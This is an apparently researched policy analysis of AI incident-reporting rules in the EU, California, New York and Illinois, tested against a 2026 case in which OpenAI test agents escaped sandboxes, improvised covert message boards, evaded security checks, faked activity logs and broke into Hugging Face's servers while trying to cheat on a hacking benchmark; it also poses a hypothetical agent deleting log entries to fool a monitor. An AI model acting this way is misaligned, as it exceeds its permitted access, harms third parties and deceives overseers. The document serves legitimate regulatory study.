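| Main rules on high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The model duty is therefore already in force for newer models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, falls into the older group.

The status of Article 73 is much less clear. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in the amended *Article 113*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* both explain that provisions the amendments did not address kept their original dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Article 73 as having applied to high-risk AI in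 regulated products since that date.

But the postponed sections include the article that defines which systems are high-risk. They also include the duty of deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to tell the provider about a serious incident, so that duty does not apply yet. Under an amended transitional rule, if a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed sections take effect, the Act will apply to that system only if the company significantly changes its design afterwards. This rule has exceptions for the Act's outright prohibitions and for systems that public authorities use.

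A regulator could reply that the Act's annexes already describe the high-risk uses and products, and that legislators would have named Article 73 if they had wanted to postpone it. The transitional rule is harder to answer, because it appears to exempt almost every high-risk system now on sale. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to cover few, if any, systems before December 2027. Until then, a company whose AI harms someone may have to report under device or cybersecurity rules, but of the AI Act's two reporting duties, only the one for models clearly operates.

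### What the AI Office can do

In the first year that Article 55 applied, a model provider that ignored it faced no fine under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface, or access to the source code.

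The Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access to the model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can also use these powers before an accident, by evaluating a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act created. In principle, it could test a model for a tendency to cheat and require changes before anyone reports harm. This approach suits model-level hazards better than the reporting duties do. But the AI Office needs some reason to choose a particular model and test, and the reports it receives under Article 55 will normally concern harm that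 has already happened. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also leave copies running elsewhere.

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office separate powers over AI systems. It alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and providers of the high-risk ones report serious incidents to it instead of to national authorities. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. A company that obstructs an investigation risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission has drafted detailed rules for these proceedings, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to that draft.

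These powers come closer to the NTSB's, but they apply to systems. For models, the Act provides for information requests and evaluations, not searches of a developer's offices. An investigator trying to find out how training produced a dangerous tendency would therefore depend heavily on what the developer handed over. The amended Act requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but does not specify staff numbers or a budget.

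Two days before the Commission's powers over models began, senior officials there said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). They were responding to hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by late November the Commission was questioning both companies, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

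## California's critical safety incident rule

California's incident-reporting rule applies only to developers of frontier models, not to companies that build products on those models. It is part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must tell the state about four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt.

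### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. They would also have had to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

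Mission Local reported that eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom. He vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rules to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

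At Newsom's request, Bommasani and other academics wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, completed in June 2025. One of its eight principles supported adverse event reporting, in which people report harm from products already in use, as they do for medical devices. The group reasoned that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and that existing agencies might be able to act on reports of harm without new powers over AI.

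SB 53 had begun as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it in July 2025 to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July draft defined most critical safety incidents more broadly than the final law does:

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
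| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights | Reportable even without harm | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Must cause death or bodily injury |
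| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to elicit deception | Same exception, and must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk; no injury needed |

Legislators narrowed the bill that September to address its opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) linked the weaker provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

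### When harm makes an incident reportable

The change to the rule on model weights matters most for hazards that are present in every copy of a model. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to report a theft of weights within five days. In California, a developer that discovers such a theft does not have to report it until somebody is hurt, and the developer may never learn what the thief did with the copy.

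The second kind of incident depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the deaths, injuries or damage must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
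- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

These limits leave out many ordinary accidents. Suppose a frontier model tends to misread drug doses, and 60 patients die in 60 hospitals that use different products built on it. The deaths involve no weapon, crime or escape from control, and they did not happen in a single incident. The developer would probably not have to report them in California, although the EU counts a single death as a serious incident. The July draft had included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have made it easier to count connected events together.

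Loss of control has a lower threshold, because one injured person is enough, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". If an agent escaped its developer's control and wiped another company's records, the developer would not have to report it under this heading unless somebody was injured.

### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth kind comes closest to a reporting trigger for a model-level hazard, because a developer may have to report a model's behaviour before it causes harm, provided the behaviour meets several conditions. Suppose a developer uses an agent to maintain its own software and discovers that the agent has deleted entries from an activity log, so that a monitoring program would not flag a forbidden action.

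The model must have used deceptive techniques. Deleting the entries probably qualifies, whereas openly ignoring an instruction would not.

The model must also have used deceptive techniques against the frontier developer. A bookkeeping assistant that fakes reconciliations deceives a customer, so the rule does not cover its behaviour, even if the same tendency could one day mislead the developer.

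The purpose of the deception must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that fakes a test result to get a higher score has deceived its developer, but perhaps not for this purpose. The law does not specify how to establish a model's purpose. A regulator could avoid arguing about purpose by looking at how the model's actions affected the monitoring.

The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. If researchers had tested whether the agent would delete log entries, they would not have to report that it did. Without this exception, developers that tested thoroughly for deception would have the most to report. The exception applies only to this kind of incident, and only to tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, although KQED and Mission Local have described the law as if it excluded safety evaluations more generally. If the agent deleted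 the entries during a test of its programming skill, the exception would not seem to apply.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is probably the hardest condition to meet. The developer has to decide whether a few missing log entries show that a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become more likely. The law provides no baseline or method for measuring the increase, so a developer that regards the deletion as a minor fault can conclude in good faith that it need not report it.

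Even a perfectly worded rule would miss some of these cases, because developers have to report an incident only after they discover it, and they may never discover that a model has deceived them.

### Who must report, and what

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

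Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for not reporting them. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty is at least 3%.

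Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use stolen model weights in an attack, the 24-hour deadline would not clearly apply until somebody had been hurt.

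A report must contain four items, as the codified text at Counsel Stack sets out:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer may amend its report later but does not have to. The list does not include the model's version, its instructions and tools, or a root-cause analysis. A developer could therefore comply by writing a few sentences that would not help anyone decide whether other copies of the model were dangerous.

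Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. OES must ask on the form why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Users will often be unable to answer, because someone who sees a chatbot behave dangerously is unlikely to know how much computing power went into training the model or whether the developer has lost control of it.

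The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature said it exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Those recipients may get versions that leave out what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

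The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires OES to send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed each year, starting on 1 January 2027. An aggregated count of AI incidents would do little to help a hospital decide whether to stop using a particular model. NASA, by contrast, publishes individual accounts of aviation hazards with the names removed.

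### A report without an investigation

SB 53 requires OES to review each developer's report but gives it no power to seize logs, question engineers or test a model, and does not require it to determine a cause. The law also does not require the developer to investigate or correct the fault. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. California does require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but this rule does not cover incident logs.

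The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the law. A lawsuit might uncover useful evidence, but its purpose would be to prove a violation, not to explain why a model behaved as it did. A developer could report an incident on time and face no lawsuit while the cause of the incident remained unknown.

The state also has few ways to learn of an incident that a developer has not reported. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Legislators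 removed contractors from these protections in the final amendments, so an outside tester who found the missing log entries would not have the same protection.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Whether or not an incident occurs, large developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their published safety frameworks must also describe how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

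These summaries are the part of SB 53 closest to surveillance of the model itself. They can describe a dangerous tendency before release and before anyone is hurt, and regular reports could show whether it is getting worse. If the developer of the log-deleting agent decides that the episode is not a critical safety incident, it might still have to mention the behaviour in its next summary, provided its assessment of catastrophic risk included that behaviour.

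However, the law does not specify what the summaries must contain at a minimum, and they give the developer's conclusions about risk, not necessarily the data behind them. If a developer reported three attempts by agents to get around monitoring in one quarter and 12 in the next, OES could not tell whether the behaviour had become more common unless the developer also reported how many tasks the agents had completed. The FDA has the same problem with device reports.

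The July draft would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, with redactions where necessary. The final law only requires them to send confidential summaries to OES, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The provision that lets OES share incident reports with other agencies does not mention these summaries, and the annual report to the legislature need not cover them. Two developers could each describe the same unexplained behaviour to OES without either learning about the other's experience.

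### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. Developers therefore do not have to classify an event three times, but an event outside California's definition will usually fall outside the other two.

New York's reporting deadline may be shorter than California's, which is 15 days from the discovery of an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred. A shorter deadline makes an emergency response easier, but developers still wouldn't have to report near misses that the definition of an incident leaves out.

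LaRoche notes that Illinois also requires annual independent audits. An auditor could examine how a developer decides which events to report, and might find reportable events that the developer had dismissed. California has since passed laws on the independence and standards of AI auditors, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws because both make companies disclose information and leave others to judge it. The comparison fits the safety frameworks that all three states require large developers to publish, but it fits California's incident reports less well because the public cannot read them.

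A federal system could replace these state rules. SB 53 already allows OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. In October 2026 a White House task force chose an official to design an incident-reporting process for AI companies, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A federal bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace* would override the incident-reporting rules in all three states.

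### How narrow should the rule be?

A narrow definition reduces the number of incidents that developers must report and OES must review. The July draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, which might have included harmless mistakes, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

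Some supporters also see the law as a cautious first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that many AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they feared it would lead to more burdensome ones, though Anthropic supported it.

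A rule that almost nothing triggers produces very little evidence, which is a problem for this defence. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An OES official told the same hearing that the Hugging Face break-in had not met the reporting threshold. The state's plans for updating the law would not automatically fix this, because SB 53 requires annual recommendations on which models and developers it should cover, but not on what counts as an incident.

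The need to protect secrets is a good reason to keep reports confidential, as California does, but a weaker reason not to require them. The argument about burden is stronger, because investigating every odd output would take far more time than filling in a short form. But legislators could require reports of serious near misses without requiring reports of everything, using a test like the FDA's for device malfunctions, which is based on the harm a repeat would be likely to cause. Such a test would exclude an employee opening the wrong folder but could cover an agent that escaped its sandbox and was stopped by chance.

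Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the law leaves whistleblowers to report specific dangers until harm has occurred. This is a fair criticism of the rules for three of the four kinds of incident, but it overlooks the rule on deception, which does not require harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious enough cases, rules on preserving data, and trial protections for developers that report early and candidly. In November, a report for Newsom also recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

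More reports would be useful only if OES could triage them well. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identify triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also urge the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Triage depends on that information, because staff need to separate a danger that requires a call to the police from a minor event that matters only if it recurs, and they can recognise a recurrence only if both reports identify the model. The four items that SB 53 requires do not guarantee that a report will identify the model.

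## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: did any reporting duty apply?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without any human telling them to. Neither California's law nor the EU's clearly required OpenAI to report this. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack, and no law clearly required the company to report those either.

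### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. But much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the technical report it published on 26 August.

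The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

This timeline follows OpenAI's two accounts:

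| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet from environments that OpenAI had closed off | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
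| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI had closed the known flaws and restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
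| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the attack and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and it detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No one has reported any physical injury.

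Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI agrees that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

OpenAI's repair also dealt with only part of the problem. The company fixed flaws in the shared service, but agents running on the research model soon found another way to communicate. OpenAI had trained that model while the first message board existed. It later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training had reinforced them. The hazard was in the model itself, so closing one route in the service did not remove it.

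The agents' behavior also depended on the instructions and software surrounding the model. When OpenAI later repeated the test with those used in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Monitoring ordinary ChatGPT use might therefore have revealed very little of the danger.

### California's four categories

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, applied California's definition of a critical safety incident to the case. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they found that three of the definition's four categories did not apply, because each requires serious harm, and that the fourth was doubtful.

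Unauthorised access to a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. In this incident the model carried out the attack, and OpenAI has not reported that anyone took the model's weights.

The category of harm from a catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the break-in, because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the break-in fell far short of the required scale of deaths, injuries or damage.

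In ordinary language, "loss of control" describes the event best. The agents spent days on networks that OpenAI had meant to keep them out of, and OpenAI did not know they were there. But this category also requires death or bodily injury.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish their tasks.

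The evidence of deception is now stronger. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

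The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't help OpenAI. ExploitGym measures hacking ability on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

The last condition is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass injury or destruction. A regulator could reply by citing OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. But because the law sets no baseline, OpenAI could stand by that assessment and still conclude that the condition was not met.

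California's emergency office, OES, took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, when less evidence of deception was public.

The office later defended the rule by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a good reason to leave out an ordinary attack on a developer's payroll system, but a weaker one for leaving out an attack by the developer's own model on someone else, which is much closer to the dangers that led California to write the law.

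Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in. It probably had a better chance of doing so. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm, but not whether its agents had been deceptive.

### Does the deception rule require reading a model's intentions?

Whether the rule applies depends on the purpose of a model's deception, and the evidence on that is mixed. In extracts OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over an attack, then continued when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Others read the message board and refused to take part. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, so a regulator looking for the model's intention would find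 many different statements.

Written reasoning can also leave out important information. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters cites research in which disclosure rates were mostly below 20%. An agent may have learned to avoid a monitor without ever mentioning this in its reasoning.

A regulator that looked at effects instead of the agents' intent could count the faked logs as deceptive because they made the monitoring record false.

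But the developer has to interpret the rule before any regulator does. If it decides that its agents were only trying to complete a task, it will not file a report, and OES may never learn that there was a question to settle. The law therefore lets the developer's view of the model's purpose decide whether the state learns of the event, even though it does not strictly require anyone to determine what the model intended.

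SB 53 also requires the analysis too early. An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB when somebody dies or the flight controls fail, and investigators find out why afterwards. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs and published its detailed account of the agents' behaviour 37 days after connecting them to the attack, but SB 53 allows 15 days for a report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires information that a report is supposed to produce. A trigger based on observable facts, such as an agent reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, would avoid this problem.

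### When would a report have been due?

SB 53's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not say who in the company has to know. OpenAI's timeline offers at least four possible dates. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that each discovery was reportable, and also shows the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's Code of Practice:

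| Date of discovery | What OpenAI staff had found | California: 15 days | EU Code: 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | 10 June | 31 May |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network | 12 July | 2 July |
| 5 July | Administrator-level break-in at OpenAI | 20 July | 10 July |
| 20 July | Link to the attack on Hugging Face | 4 August | 25 July |

If the reporting period had started on 26 May, the California report would have been due 31 days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If it had started on 20 July, the report would have been due two weeks after OpenAI told the public about the incident.

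This does not mean OpenAI missed a deadline in June. The attack had not yet happened, and forbidden internet access alone was even further from meeting California's definition than the later break-in. The date is also approximate, because OpenAI says only that its team noticed the activity around then. What seems an obvious warning in hindsight may have looked like routine cheating in May.

There were already signs that the behaviour could affect outsiders. OpenAI later found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload had used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it does not say whether anyone knew about it at the time.

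A report in June might not have prevented anything, since OES has no power to investigate. The main benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to decide whether to report the behaviour and then describe it. The people who handled the July outage would then have been more likely to hear about it.

### An unreleased model under the EU AI Act

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and a break-in at another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. But the Code only helps developers meet the duties in the AI Act, and it is unclear whether the Act covered this test.

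The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules for both reasons. He points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption covers the tests in which a dangerous ability is most likely to appear first. Aviation investigators, by contrast, cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

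Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply to a system that a company deploys only internally, or whose output people use in the EU. That reading could cover an unreleased model that OpenAI's engineers use to write code. It applies less clearly here, because OpenAI was measuring what the research model could do, and such testing may come before even internal deployment.

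The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, in which a company gathers data on how a system performs. OpenAI had planned a test inside a sandbox, and its agents reached the real world by accident, so the phrase does not fit the incident well.

The dispute is therefore about whether to follow the exemption's wording or its purpose. The exemption presumably exists so that developers can experiment before their work affects anyone, and that reason no longer applies once an experiment damages another company. However, legislators excluded real-world testing from the exemption but did not exclude accidents. They also kept other EU laws in force during research, so victims still have some protection. For the research model, the wording seems to favour OpenAI.

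Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale, so it would not cover tests of a model that OpenAI was already selling in the EU.

Even then, the event would have to be a serious incident. The theft of code and credentials is not clearly "serious harm to property", and no one has shown that the attack infringed fundamental rights.

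The Commission heard about the incident quickly. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public. Anthropic had just disclosed attacks by its own models on three companies. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well inside the Code's limit. However, a private briefing is not the same as the written report the Code describes, which includes a chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

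OpenAI did file an incident report in a less harmful case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says outside researchers discovered this and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. Neither side has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. If OpenAI considered the wiki takeover reportable, it is hard to see why a break-in at a working company would not be, but one voluntary filing does not establish what the law requires.

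### The official inquiries

The Commission does not need to show that OpenAI failed to report the incident. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models and infrastructure, and the Commission's inquiry appears to focus on those duties.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On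 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

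People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. A finding on those grounds would bring tests of unreleased models in general under the Act without any change to the reporting rules. OpenAI might also object that the attack happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

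California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. OES's view that no report was due would make it hard to bring a case over the failure to file one, but he could also examine whether OpenAI followed its own published safety framework, as the law requires. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, and 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents. These inquiries may reveal more about what OpenAI knew in May than any incident report would have, but they began only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly.

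### Proposals to widen the trigger

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

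The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and the word "could" might extend the definition to some failed attempts. The behaviour that OpenAI's team noticed in May might still fall outside the definition, which concerns danger to third parties, because the agents were mostly exploiting OpenAI's own systems. For the same reason, a model that took over its developer's network but attacked nobody else might never trigger a report.

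Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, argued that such a rule would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring every training run could be expensive, but SB 53 covers only developers that train models above a very high computing threshold, and California could limit the monitoring duty to the largest of those developers.

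The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and lawmakers did not rewrite the definition.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Only the legislature, however, can change which incidents must be reported under SB 53.

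The federal FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers do not require harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception that subverts the developer's controls, and loss of control of a model.

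If an escape from a sandbox counts as loss of control, the bill would have covered the attack and probably the forbidden internet access in May. A report on the internet access would have been due around 29 May. But the bill's wording would allow a developer to argue that it had not lost control of a model it could still switch off. The bill has not become law. In August, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked, and OpenAI's head of global affairs expected a national law no sooner than early 2027.

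Arnold and Llerena instead propose requiring reports of the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risk. Their examples are unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. The July attack fits all three, and the May observation fits at least the last. Under this test, a developer would not have to decide whether its agents had been deceptive or how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

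The test's weakness is that a developer would have to guess what its regulator already understands. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency write and revise detailed rules, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine the next. Their proposal to legislators is not a bill, and the existing state laws do not use this test.

One objection to all four efforts is that broad reporting duties produce useless reports. If developers had to report every attempt to cheat, OES would learn mainly that models cheat. Küsters makes a similar point about monitoring, that a warning sign appearing across millions of runs is too common to act on.

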